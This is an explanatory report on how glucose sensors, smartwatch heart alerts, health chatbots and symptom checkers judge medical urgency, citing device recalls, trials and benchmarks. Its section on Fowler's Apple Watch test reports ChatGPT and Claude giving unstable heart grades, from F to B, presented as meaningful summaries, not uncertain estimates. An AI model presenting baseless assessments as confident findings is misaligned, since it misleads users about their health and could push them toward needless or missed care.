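Doctors also recognise a third level of hypoglycaemia, which has no glucose threshold and means that the person is too confused or drowsy to treat the low without help.

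The G7's Urgent Low alarm goes off at 55 mg/dL (about 3.1 mmol/L) or below, and the user can't change that level. A second alarm, Urgent Low Soon, warns that glucose will probably reach 55 within 20 minutes.

Glucose is reported in mg/dL or mmol/L, and confusing the two can lead to the opposite of the right treatment. A handwritten "20" in mg/dL is a life-threatening low that needs sugar, but in mmol/L it equals 360 mg/dL, a very high reading that may need insulin.

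### What else decides the urgency

An assistant should consider symptoms first. Shaking, sweating and hunger suggest low blood glucose that the person can still treat, while confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness makes it an emergency. Someone who is awake and can swallow should take fast-acting sugar, usually 15 to 20 grams, and test again after 15 minutes. Someone who can't swallow safely could choke on food or drink. They need an ambulance and, if available, glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose and is given by injection or nasal spray.

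A lack of symptoms is weak reassurance at night. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a review, explains that the body's hormonal response to low glucose weakens during sleep and that lows are less likely to wake people with type 1 diabetes than people without it. The review cites a CGM study that found lows on 8.5% of nights, with an average of 81 minutes spent low. Patients, families and carers did not notice almost half of these episodes.

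The direction of change matters too. A steady reading of 75 mg/dL may need only watching, while one falling by 3 mg/dL a minute will pass 55 in under seven minutes. In Dexcom's test, when the sensor showed a fall of more than 2 mg/dL a minute, blood glucose was falling 93% of the time but falling that fast only 33% of the time. An assistant can therefore trust the direction the sensor shows more than the speed.

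Insulin still active from an earlier dose, called insulin on board, can keep lowering glucose for hours. A person at 75 mg/dL who injected a large dose 30 minutes ago and then skipped dinner is in more danger than someone at 65 mg/dL who takes no glucose-lowering drugs. The glucose trace doesn't include the dose, so the assistant has to ask about it or find it in a connected insulin record.

People without diabetes also have glucose readings below 70 mg/dL. *LLM-CGM* (Healey and Kohane, 2024) used sensor records from five people with either prediabetes or no diabetes. The lowest reading in each record was between 58 and 69 mg/dL. An assistant that treated every value below 70 as a medical problem would have alarmed all five.

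### Ketoacidosis with a near-normal glucose

High glucose is dangerous partly because it can accompany diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and releases acids called ketones, which build up in the blood. The person may feel sick, vomit, have stomach pain, breathe fast and deeply, and become drowsy. DKA is one of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test that a later section covers.

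Glucose is usually high in DKA, but some people develop the condition with glucose below 200 mg/dL, which doctors call euglycaemic DKA. The risk is higher in people who take SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. These drugs keep blood glucose down while ketones rise. Pregnancy, fasting and illness with vomiting also raise the risk, particularly if the person has cut back on insulin because they aren't eating.

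A person with type 1 diabetes who is vomiting and has a glucose reading of 160 mg/dL could need hospital care even if every reading in their record is in range. A standard CGM doesn't measure ketones, but a finger-prick ketone meter does. A ketone result of 3 mmol/L or more calls for emergency care whatever the glucose reading is. An assistant that looks only for glucose values outside the target range will miss these cases, even if the sensor is accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

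### The Libre 3 sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, roughly half of them already used or expired. By then the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US.

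The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed the correction in Class I, its most serious category. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives a later count of 860 reported serious injuries and seven reported deaths as of 7 January 2026. Abbott has associated these reports with the fault, but they don't prove that a sensor caused each injury.

Eating a snack in response to one false low does little harm, but repeated false lows over an extended period can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate and to delay or skip insulin, and missing insulin can cause DKA. An assistant that recommends sugar after every low reading, without questioning the sensor, would add to that harm. Repeated lows without symptoms are a reason to compare the sensor with a blood glucose meter and to check its serial number with the manufacturer.

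Sensors can also read too high. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) describes an earlier recall for this fault, with two reported injuries and no deaths. Taking insulin for a false high can cause a severe low. Abbott and Dexcom both tell users to rely on a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading doesn't match how they feel.

### False, missed and silenced alarms

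In Dexcom's clinic test, 47% of the 1,211 alarms set at 55 mg/dL were true, meaning that blood glucose was at or below 55 within 15 minutes of the alarm. Most of the false alarms still signalled a milder low, since glucose was below 70 for 88% of all alarms. The sensor also missed 17% of the 298 events in which blood glucose was at or below 55. With the alarm set at 70, 18% of alarms were false and the sensor missed 8% of events.

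Alarms at home are probably true less often. Staff in the study raised and lowered participants' glucose, which made lows more common than on an ordinary night, and the 12-hour clinic sessions didn't test the effect of sleeping on the sensor. A low reading that lasts can also be false. In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Management of Neonates With Persistent Hypoglycemia*, staff reviewed 13 episodes in which a newborn's sensor had stayed low for over an hour. Two were true lows. Blood glucose was normal in the other 11, seven of which happened in the first 24 hours after the sensor was inserted. Newborns in hospital differ from adults at home, but Dexcom's readings in adults were also less accurate on the first day, so it's still worth asking how long the sensor has been in.

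Users can quieten a glucose sensor in several ways. Dexcom's *How do I turn off G7 CGM alerts that I don’t need?* explains that Urgent Low is one of the few alarms they can't switch off individually, though they can set it to vibrate. It sounds even on a muted phone unless the user has turned on Silence All, which stops the sound and vibration of every glucose alarm for up to six hours. For the adjustable Low alarm, Dexcom suggests choosing the level at which the user responds, so someone who ignores an alarm at 80 but acts at 65 would set it to 65. A lower setting reduces alarm fatigue but leaves less time to act.

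Some people who use CGMs have little reason to keep the alarms on. Levels, a company that offers CGMs to people interested in general wellness, explains how to switch off overnight alarms in *I got a Critical Low Alarm from Dexcom. What should I do?*, but warns that medical users must not follow those instructions. Such instructions don't show how many people with diabetes silence their alarms.

Alarms can also go unheard. The FDA announced a recall of Dexcom receivers, the handheld displays that some people use instead of a phone, because a speaker fault could stop the alarm from sounding. The agency listed at least 56 injuries and no deaths. The recall covered more than 700,000 receivers worldwide, according to MedTech Dive (2025). On phones, alarms play only through headphones when they are connected. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a night without alarms as evidence that glucose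 stayed safe.

### What researchers have tested

Guo and colleagues compared a language model's answers with those of diabetes specialists. They built 12 cases from real CGM traces, nine from people with type 1 diabetes and three from people with type 2, and added invented patient histories. Six senior UK clinicians wrote 144 answers to patients' questions on topics such as glucose patterns, food, medication and worry. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions using extracts from guidelines. Ordinary software had already calculated the glucose statistics, and the researchers instructed the model to avoid prescribing treatment.

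Three clinicians rated each answer without being told who had written it. The model's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and those written by clinicians averaged 3.58, with the largest gap in empathy. The raters correctly identified the source in 81% of ratings, so they weren't fully blind. The model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, but the statistical analysis found no sign that length explained the difference in overall quality.

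*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, the study's April preprint, also reports major safety concerns in 3 of 432 ratings for each source, and minor concerns in 40 ratings of the model's answers and 42 of the clinicians'. The raters agreed poorly on clinical accuracy, with a score of 0.09 for single ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study tested counselling, and Guo and colleagues state that it did not assess real-time risk management. A high score for explaining past glucose patterns is therefore little evidence that the model would respond well to dangerously low glucose in real time.

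In *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic and the interpretation of questions. In their system, CGM-Agent, the language model never receives the raw readings. It interprets the user's question and chooses a function, then software on the user's device does the calculation. They tested six models with 4,180 questions about the records of 19 people with diabetes.

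On template questions with exact dates, three of the models gave the correct value 94% of the time. The team also collected 30 questions from three CGM users, and the best model reached 88% on questions based on them. Many of the errors came from vague wording, such as "this afternoon", which could start at noon or at one o'clock. The system analyzes past data, and the team designed it not to suggest actions such as insulin changes.

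That design protects privacy, but summary figures can hide an emergency. A 20-minute drop to 45 mg/dL takes up 0.1% of a two-week record, so the average and the time in range would barely change. To judge urgency, an assistant needs the latest reading, its time, the direction of change, and any recent very low values.

The older LLM-CGM benchmark shows that a model can calculate an average correctly and still fail on questions about low glucose. Healey and Kohane gave GPT-4 ten records, five simulated and five real, and scored its answers to 26 of the 30 questions they had written. In one set-up the model wrote a single program to answer each question, and in the other it could run its code and revise it.

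| Question | Correct with one program (of 10) | Correct with revisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| What was my lowest glucose? | 10 | 10 |
| Did I have a low at night? | 10 | 7 |
| When was my most recent low? | 7 | 9 |
| How long did my last low go on? | 5 | 2 |
| How many lows did I have? | 3 | 3 |

The benchmark also includes a question about whether a low reading was likely to be a sensor error, which matters a great deal for urgency. Healey and Kohane did not score it because their records contained no documented sensor errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, and CGM-Agent's results suggest that newer models with ready-made functions handle the calculations much better. Neither study's results show whether a model can recognise a false low.

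Other studies have a similar focus. *A case study on using a large language model* found that GPT-4 calculated nine of ten standard measures correctly for all ten cases, and clinicians gave its written summaries average safety scores of at least 9.5 out of 10. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare the quality of glucose control in pairs of invented profiles. *DM-Bench* (2025) is much larger. It uses a month of data from 15,000 people, and its questions cover topics from time in range to which workouts lower glucose. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight benchmarks, three of them on diabetes, and found that they mostly tested data analysis.

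None of the three main studies (Guo et al., Cui et al. and Healey et al.) tested whether a model can tell an emergency from a sensor error and recommend the right action. A suitable test would include falsely low readings, missing insulin records and DKA with normal glucose.

### An overnight reading of 50

Suppose a woman's phone shows at three in the morning that her husband's CGM reads 50 mg/dL. He has type 1 diabetes and is asleep beside her, and she asks an assistant what to do. Suppose also that of 100 such readings, 40 are true lows and 60 are false lows that occur when blood glucose is normal.

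If the assistant always told her to call an ambulance and wait, the crew would make 60 trips for false readings. The 40 people with true lows would get help, but most could have taken sugar within a minute. Telling her to watch for symptoms would prevent needless calls, but about 20 of the 40 true lows could go untreated if families miss half of them, as in the study of night-time lows.

The better advice is to wake him. If he won't wake, has a seizure or can't swallow, she should call an ambulance and give glucagon if she has it. If he wakes and can swallow, he should do a finger-prick test at once and take sugar if it is low. If he has symptoms or no meter within reach, he should take the sugar without testing first.

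Suppose a meter correctly identifies 95% of true lows and 95% of normal values. If 40 of 100 readings were taken during true lows, the meter would detect 38 of them and wrongly report 3 of the 60 normal values as low. A low result would raise the chance of a true low from 40% to about 93%, and a normal result would cut it to about 3%.

Suppose a more capable assistant considers the shape of the trace, the time of the last insulin dose and earlier compression lows, and correctly classifies 80% of both groups. It would improve on the raw reading but still miss 8 true lows and flag 12 false ones. After an "all clear" from the assistant, the chance of a true low would be 14%, which is far too high to go back to sleep under the threshold from the first section.

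| Response | True lows treated at once (of 40) | False lows that lead to an ambulance call (of 60) | False lows that lead to sugar (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance and wait | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Wait for symptoms | About 20, once noticed | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the assistant's estimate | 32 | 0 | 12 |
| Finger-prick test, sugar if low | 38 | 0 | 3 |
| Sugar without a test | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The table assumes that everyone can wake and swallow. A finger-prick test is better than the assistant's estimate because it measures blood from a different part of the body and is unaffected by pressure on the sensor. The estimate depends on a sensor that may be under the sleeper's arm, and another sensor reading five minutes later may have the same fault.

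Taking sugar without testing first treats the most lows, so it is the right choice when a test would delay treatment. One unnecessary dose usually does little harm, but doing this every night would leave a faulty sensor undiscovered, which is how the Libre 3 errors became dangerous. One normal meter result doesn't rule out a low, so the user should also move off the sensor, keep the alarm on and test again after 15 minutes. If the user's glucose is stable and the two meter errors are independent, a second normal result lowers the chance of a true low to about 0.2%.

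A second measurement is just as useful for the person who is vomiting with a glucose of 160 mg/dL. The glucose trace doesn't show the ketone level, but a ketone meter can measure it in seconds. If the person has type 1 diabetes, keeps vomiting and has no way to test for ketones, the assistant should send them to the emergency department.

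## Smartwatch heart alerts and chatbots that read watch data

An Apple Watch warns of a possible irregular rhythm only after at least five irregular readings, spread over an hour or more. That delay suits atrial fibrillation (AF), which often isn't an emergency. It would be dangerous with low glucose, where a sensor's urgent alarm goes off as soon as a reading falls to 55 mg/dL. Researchers have studied the watch alerts in hundreds of thousands of people. Chatbots that read the same watch data have been tested much less, and the early results are poor.

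### How a watch infers an irregular rhythm

Most smartwatches measure the pulse with light, a method explained in *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues, 2025). The watch shines light into the skin, and a detector measures how much comes back. That amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels, so software can time the gaps between pulses. In atrial fibrillation, the gaps vary without a pattern. Early beats also make the gaps uneven, and movement or poor blood flow in the skin can distort the signal. The alert is based only on pulse timing because the light sensor doesn't record the heart's electrical activity.

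Apple (2020) describes the rule behind its notification:

1. Every two to four hours, if the wearer is still enough, the watch records a tachogram, a plot of the time between heartbeats.
2. If the software classes the tachogram as irregular, the watch records more of them, as often as it can but at least 15 minutes apart.
3. If five of six consecutive tachograms, counting the first, are irregular within 48 hours, the wearer gets a notification.
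4. If two tachograms are regular before that point, the count starts again and the watch returns to its usual schedule.

A rough calculation illustrates how repeated readings reduce false alarms. Suppose 10% of readings from a person with a normal rhythm look irregular, and the errors are independent. A watch that alerted after one irregular reading would raise roughly one false alarm a day. Under Apple's rule, at least four of the next five readings must also be irregular, which has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of happening. If the person is in sustained AF and each reading has a 90% chance of detecting it, the chance of meeting that requirement is 92%. Real errors aren't independent, though. Someone with frequent early beats may have many irregular readings in a row, so the rule is better at preventing false alarms from a passing arm movement than from a different rhythm problem.

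The watch misses short episodes and any that occur while it is on the charger. Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, gave watches to 30 people with known AF who already had an implanted heart rhythm monitor. Over six months the implants recorded 70 AF episodes of an hour or more, but people were wearing the watch during only 35 of them. The watch gave notifications for 21 of those 35, with one false alarm, so it caught 60% of the episodes that occurred while it was worn and 30% of all the episodes. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, also reports that detection in people who had recently had a stroke depended on the length of the episode and on how long they wore the watch. An assistant shouldn't treat the absence of a notification as evidence of a normal rhythm.

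### How 34% and 84% can both be true

The Apple Heart Study tested the notification on 419,297 people who had not reported having AF. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a notification. The share was 3.2% among people aged 65 or over, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, written for heart rhythm specialists.

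After someone received a notification, the study team offered them a video consultation and posted them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 patches returned with usable data, 153 (34%) showed AF. Yet the study's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, was 0.84.

The two figures come from different groups and times. The 34% covers everyone who returned a usable patch. The patch arrived by post some time after the first notification, and early AF comes and goes, so a person could have had AF on the day of the alert but a normal rhythm throughout the week they wore the patch. The 0.84 covers only the 86 people who received another notification while wearing the patch, which let the researchers compare the alert with an ECG from the same time.

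| Group | People | AF on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a usable patch | 450 | 153 (34%) |
| Had another notification while wearing it | 86 | 72 (84%) at the time of the alert |
| Had no further notification | 364 | At most 81 (22%) |

The chance that a first notification is correct probably lies between 34% and 84%. The lower figure is probably too low, because a patch can't detect AF that has already stopped. People who get a second alert within a week probably have AF more often, so the 84% is probably too high. Only about one in five of the people who received notifications returned a usable patch, and the rest may have differed from them.

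A study of Fitbit devices found the same gap. Abdelrazik and colleagues report that 32% of the study's 1,057 usable patches showed AF, although the positive predictive value was 98%. A Chinese study of Huawei and Honor devices confirmed AF in 227 of the 262 people it followed up (87%), but it used clinical examinations and hospital tests as well as monitoring, so this figure isn't directly comparable.

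### False alarms, worry and extra appointments

Alerts from other home devices can be much less reliable. Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, analysed part of MIPACT, a University of Michigan study that gave patients an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure cuff. Between March and July 2019, the team asked new participants to report any irregular-heartbeat alert. The analysis covers 86 people who did, five of whom had AF.

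Most of those alerts came from the cuff, which was the only source for 71 people. The watch was the only source for one person, three people had alerts from both devices, and 11 couldn't remember which device it was. The low yield of 6% is therefore evidence about the cuff and almost no evidence about the watch. Even the five cases seem to include a person whose watch ECG suggested AF but whose week-long monitor showed only a normal rhythm. When a user writes something like "my device says my heartbeat is irregular", an assistant should first ask which device.

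The team reached 76 of the 86 people and asked how they felt about the alert. Twenty-six (34%) reported mild anxiety and six (8%) reported moderate anxiety. The team then asked for six watch ECGs over three days and sent a week-long monitor only to people whose ECGs showed AF or were unclear. Of the 59 who sent at least one ECG, five needed the monitor. Medical records three years later showed one more case of AF. Records can miss AF that causes no symptoms, but the result suggests a few free measurements at home can spare most people further tests.

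In *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children*, Zahedivash, Chubb and colleagues (2023) found both useful and needless alerts. They searched the records of a children's hospital at Stanford for mentions of the Apple Watch and found 41 patients with a confirmed rhythm disorder. For 29 of them, the watch data led to a new diagnosis. One patient had palpitations and chest tightness for six years, which doctors attributed to asthma. A patch worn for two weeks found nothing, but about a year later a watch ECG recorded a fast abnormal rhythm during an attack.

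Another 73 children had used the watch to monitor their hearts and had no rhythm disorder. Eighteen of them (25%) had come to the clinic mainly because of an alert. These figures can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because the hospital has no record of children who had an alert but didn't come in. Apple designed the alerts for adults and limits its ECG app to people aged 22 or over, so some families had entered a false age or used a parent's watch. An assistant that learns the wearer is 13 should give the watch's rhythm label little weight.

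### Whether screening helps, and what to do after an alert

The best recent evidence comes from EQUAL, a randomised trial in the Netherlands reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026). The researchers recruited 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Half had to wear a watch for at least 12 hours a day for six months, and half received standard care. A remote team reviewed the watch ECGs within 24 hours. Doctors diagnosed new AF in 21 people with a watch (9.6%) and five without one (2.3%).

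More than half of the people diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms, while all five people diagnosed in the other group had them, according to HealthDay's *Smartwatches help detect hidden dangerous heart rhythm problems clinical trial finds*. The extra diagnoses matter only if treatment prevents strokes, and a six-month trial of 437 people is too small to show that. A much larger trial, Heartline, enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over to study AF diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. It assigned three people to a watch for every one assigned to no watch, according to *The Heartline Experience*.

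The benefit of detecting silent AF builds up over months and years, so an AF notification usually calls for a doctor's appointment within days. If an assistant had sent all 2,161 people with notifications in the Apple Heart Study to an emergency department, most of the visits would probably have been unnecessary, including many by people who did have AF. Symptoms such as chest pain or fainting still call for an ambulance, whatever the watch shows. Someone who feels well should record a watch ECG straight away if the watch can do so, because the rhythm may be normal again by the time a doctor checks it.

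### A heart grade that ranged from F to B

The Apple notification is designed to answer one narrow question, but a chatbot with access to the whole record will try to answer much broader ones. In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* reprints his account.

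When Fowler asked ChatGPT to score his heart health, it gave him an F. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. He repeated the question several times, and the grades ranged from F to B. Claude gave him a C, and its grades varied between C and B-. His own doctor disagreed with the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, reviewed ChatGPT's analysis and called it "baseless".

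Part of the problem was that both chatbots treated rough estimates as measurements. ChatGPT based much of its grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. A laboratory measures it with a treadmill and a mask, while the watch estimates it. Apple says it has validated the estimates, but independent researchers found that they can be too low by an average of 13%. ChatGPT also relied on heart rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main factor. ChatGPT gave less weight to Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol results, which are better established guides to heart risk.

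The chatbots also lacked a sound baseline. Fowler's resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently. ChatGPT had earlier advised him to tell his doctor about a "notable increase" in that rate. That mild advice would be sensible if the increase were real, but an assistant should first check whether it began the day he changed watches. The person with a pulse of 118 and a usual rate of 64 has a more useful baseline if both numbers come from the same device. A letter grade has no baseline unless someone defines what each grade means.

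The instability alone would make the grade useless for triage, because a score that can range from F to B for the same person can't separate people who need care from people who don't. ChatGPT sometimes forgot Fowler's age and sex between conversations, and sometimes left out his recent blood tests. Asking several times and taking the middle answer would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't correct an error that affects every answer, such as a VO2 max estimate that is too low.

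A user also can't tell from an F whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or exercise more. Fowler went for a run and then contacted his doctor, but another user could have gone to hospital. Topol also warned that a good grade could falsely reassure someone who is ill. Ticong (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* that both chatbots presented their grades as meaningful summaries, not as uncertain estimates.

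OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots, and that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Both companies said their products don't replace doctors or make diagnoses. Fowler replied that the chatbots could have declined to give a grade, as they did when he asked at what age he might die.

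One man's test can't show how often such errors occur, and OpenAI has since used newer models in a wider release. Larger studies of how people use these tools are starting. In November, Apple began one that aims to recruit 200,000 people in the United States, according to Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*. It may show what people ask, but researchers would also need to know what was wrong with each person to judge whether the answers had the right urgency.

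### An assistant that monitors heart rhythm

Letting ordinary software do the measuring can avoid some of these faults. In *VitalAgent*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, chooses among 29 software tools and explains their results without ever receiving the raw heart signal. CGM-Agent works in much the same way with glucose data.

The team tested VitalAgent on VitalBench, their own set of 1,862 questions about wearable recordings. VitalAgent correctly answered 86% of questions about the current moment, such as "Is there AF right now?", but only 56% of those about a longer period. The best of the other systems, which didn't have the same tools, scored 55% and 30%. Questions about the highest heart rate over a period were a common source of errors. Long-term patterns, which Fowler wanted to know about, remained difficult even with exact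 calculations available.

VitalBench also includes a monitoring test, for which the team replayed 90.2 hours of ECG recordings from 69 people in 10-second windows. The recordings contain 47 episodes of AF (including atrial flutter, a related rhythm). The system raises an alert when three windows in a row meet its criteria for AF. Zhu and colleagues compared four versions:

- The timing rule uses only the intervals between heartbeats.
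- ECGFounder, a model trained on ECG recordings, reads the shape of the trace as well.
- The combined version counts a window as AF if either method does.
- The last version adds a language model as a judge of urgency. The judge sees a summary of the past five minutes and can consult clinical guidelines.

The hourly rates and the roughly 82 hours of recordings with known rhythm labels give the total number of unmatched alerts, meaning alerts during periods without AF.

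| Version | Windows classified correctly | Episodes that met the AF criteria (of 47) | Episodes without a new alert (of 47) | Unmatched alerts per hour | Unmatched alerts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing rule | 81.6% | 31 | 23 (48.9%) | 4.1 | 337 |
| ECGFounder | 87.4% | 33 | 35 (74.5%) | 0.2 | 17 |
| Combined | 79.1% | 35 | 35 (74.5%) | 3.4 | 278 |
| Combined, with judge | 79.1% | 35 | 32 (68.1%) | 3.9 | 317 |

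The judge produced alerts for three more episodes, but it also produced 39 more unmatched alerts, or 13 for each extra episode. That trade-off would be worthwhile for cardiac arrest but not for AF, because an AF alert an hour later would usually do just as well and frequent false alerts cause alarm fatigue. Zhu and colleagues see "no clear net benefit" from the judge in this set-up.

The judge had little chance to do better because it could only add alerts. It could raise an alert's urgency, which made the system send a new one, but it couldn't cancel an alert that the fixed rules had triggered. The team made a larger mistake earlier, when it combined the two detectors. ECGFounder alone produced new alerts for 12 episodes, with 17 unmatched alerts. The combined version produced alerts for the same number of episodes, with 278 unmatched alerts. A judge that could cancel alerts might have removed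 many of the extra ones, but it might also have cancelled some true ones.

### Counting windows or counting episodes

ECGFounder had the best score for recognising 10-second windows with AF, at 99.8%, but one of the worst for missed alerts, with no new alert in 35 of the 47 episodes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the alert rules. In 14 episodes, the system never found three consecutive windows that met its criteria, and 11 of them were too short for that to be possible. In the other 21, the criteria were met, but the system sent nothing because an earlier alert in the same recording was still open. Users in those cases may already have had a warning, so "no new alert" overstates the number of people left uninformed.

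Scoring by window gives long episodes more weight. Suppose a person has one AF episode that lasts an hour and nine that last 30 seconds each. A system that detects only the long one finds 360 of 387 ten-second AF windows, a sensitivity of 93%, but only one of the ten episodes. The window score is useful to a doctor who wants to know how much time a patient spends in AF, but a user who wants a warning for every episode needs the episode score.

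Window accuracy has the same weakness here as in the ECG image tests, because a system that never reported AF would have classified about 94% of the labelled windows correctly, more than any of the four versions. The number of false alerts per day is easier to interpret. At 3.9 an hour, a person would get about 93 a day. In the Apple Heart Study, about 1 person in 200 received any notification in roughly four months. The two studies involved different people and different signals, but much of that gap must come from the fact that Apple required repeated readings over an hour or more, while VitalAgent used 30 seconds. The monitoring test also used continuous ECGs, whereas a watch records an ECG only when the wearer touches it, so an assistant that relied on the pulse sensor would have less information.

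### What regulators ask of an alert and of a chatbot

Apple had to give the FDA evidence on its AF notification, and submitted data on 226 people from the Apple Heart Study who had received a notification and then worn an ECG patch. Two heart specialists read each ECG strip without knowing how the watch had classified the rhythm, and a third settled disagreements. Fifty-seven people had another notification while wearing the patch. Of these, 45 (79%) had AF at the time, and 56 had AF or another clinically important rhythm problem.

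Apple required the watch's ECG app to exceed 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, after allowing for chance. This evidence was also limited, because the calculation left out recordings that the app or the specialists couldn't classify, and only 485 of the 602 pairs were classifiable. The FDA's permission for the notification covers only people without a previous diagnosis of AF.

A chatbot that reads the same watch data may not have to show any of this. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) is non-binding guidance on low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle, published on 6 January, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether such products are medical devices or meet the rules for devices. The guidance adds that covering a product doesn't mean anyone has shown it to be safe or effective.

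| | Apple's AF notification | A chatbot within the wellness policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Detecting a rhythm that suggests AF | Encouraging general health |
| Evidence of accuracy | Comparison with ECGs that specialists had read | Validation of any values that resemble clinical ones, but none for the advice |
| Naming a disease in a notification | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Advice about care | Can prompt medical follow-up of possible AF | Can say only that seeing a professional may be helpful |

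According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that promotes general health without any link to disease does not meet the legal definition of a device. When software links a healthy lifestyle to a particular disease, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules.

General chatbots don't fit this policy well. The FDA excludes products that refer to specific diseases or recommend a specific clinical action. An assistant that tells a user "this could be a heart attack, call an ambulance" does both. Software outside the policy isn't automatically a medical device, and OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that their chatbots only provide information. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in January that AI products shouldn't make "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review, but he also said the agency's job was to "get out of the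 way".

The policy gives companies a reason to keep warnings vague. A wellness notification may suggest that a professional's evaluation could help, but it may not call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Notifications that follow these rules leave out how soon to act, which is what the user most needs to know. For example, a company couldn't use one to tell the person with a pulse of 118 that a swollen calf would make a hospital visit urgent tonight.

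Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, alongside systems that assess emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Whether a system falls under the triage entry depends on the purpose its provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. A provider that describes its chatbot as a source of general information could therefore argue that the entry doesn't apply, even if many people use the chatbot to decide whether to go to hospital.

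## Online symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask about a person's symptoms and recommend a level of care. They gave the public triage advice years before chatbots could, and researchers have audited them since at least 2015. Many checkers tell people with minor illnesses to see a doctor, and some miss a large share of emergencies.

### From questions to a disposition

A typical checker asks for the person's age, sex and main complaint, then asks fixed questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024), which tested checkers on heart attack cases, found that one asked an average of 43 questions per case.

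A symptom checker's engine turns the user's answers into triage advice. A rule engine applies if-then rules, often taken from the protocols nurses use on telephone helplines. A probability engine estimates how likely various conditions are, and its makers assign an urgency to each condition. The second design can identify the illness correctly and still give the wrong advice. In a 2020 test, when checkers listed the correct diagnosis first, their triage advice was wrong 38% of the time.

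*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that most Swedish regions use. One of its rules covers children who are very thirsty or pass a lot of urine, which can be the first sign of type 1 diabetes. Under Sweden's national triage protocol, a clinician should assess these children within a few hours. The checker extends this to 24 hours if the child has none of the following symptoms, several of which are signs of ketoacidosis: confusion, headache, vomiting, tiredness, weight loss, stomach pain or acetone-smelling breath.

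A rule engine always gives the same advice for the same answers, and a doctor who disagrees with a rule can point to it. But the engine can't show a question that nobody wrote into it. In two of the Swedish test cases, a necessary question never appeared because of gaps in the rules, and most testers received advice that wasn't urgent enough.

### What the audits found

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, set the pattern for later tests. They tested symptom checkers on 45 vignettes (short written patient cases). Fifteen needed emergency care (such as a pulmonary embolism), 15 needed non-emergency care (such as an ear infection) and 15 needed only self-care (such as a cold). The checkers recommended the right level of care 57% of the time overall, with 80% for emergencies, 55% for non-emergency cases and 33% for self-care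 cases.

Four years later, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies as England's National Health Service (NHS) was introducing an online version of its 111 helpline. Most of the studies that examined triage advice found checkers less accurate or more cautious than clinicians. A Dutch system told people to see a doctor in 85% of cases, including some that were suitable for self-care. In four NHS pilots, agreement with clinical experts ranged from 30% to 95%. The clearest exceptions were Babylon's studies of its own app. In one of them, the app scored 88% and doctors 76%. No study found that checkers had harmed patients, but most of the studies were short and small, and Chambers and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety.

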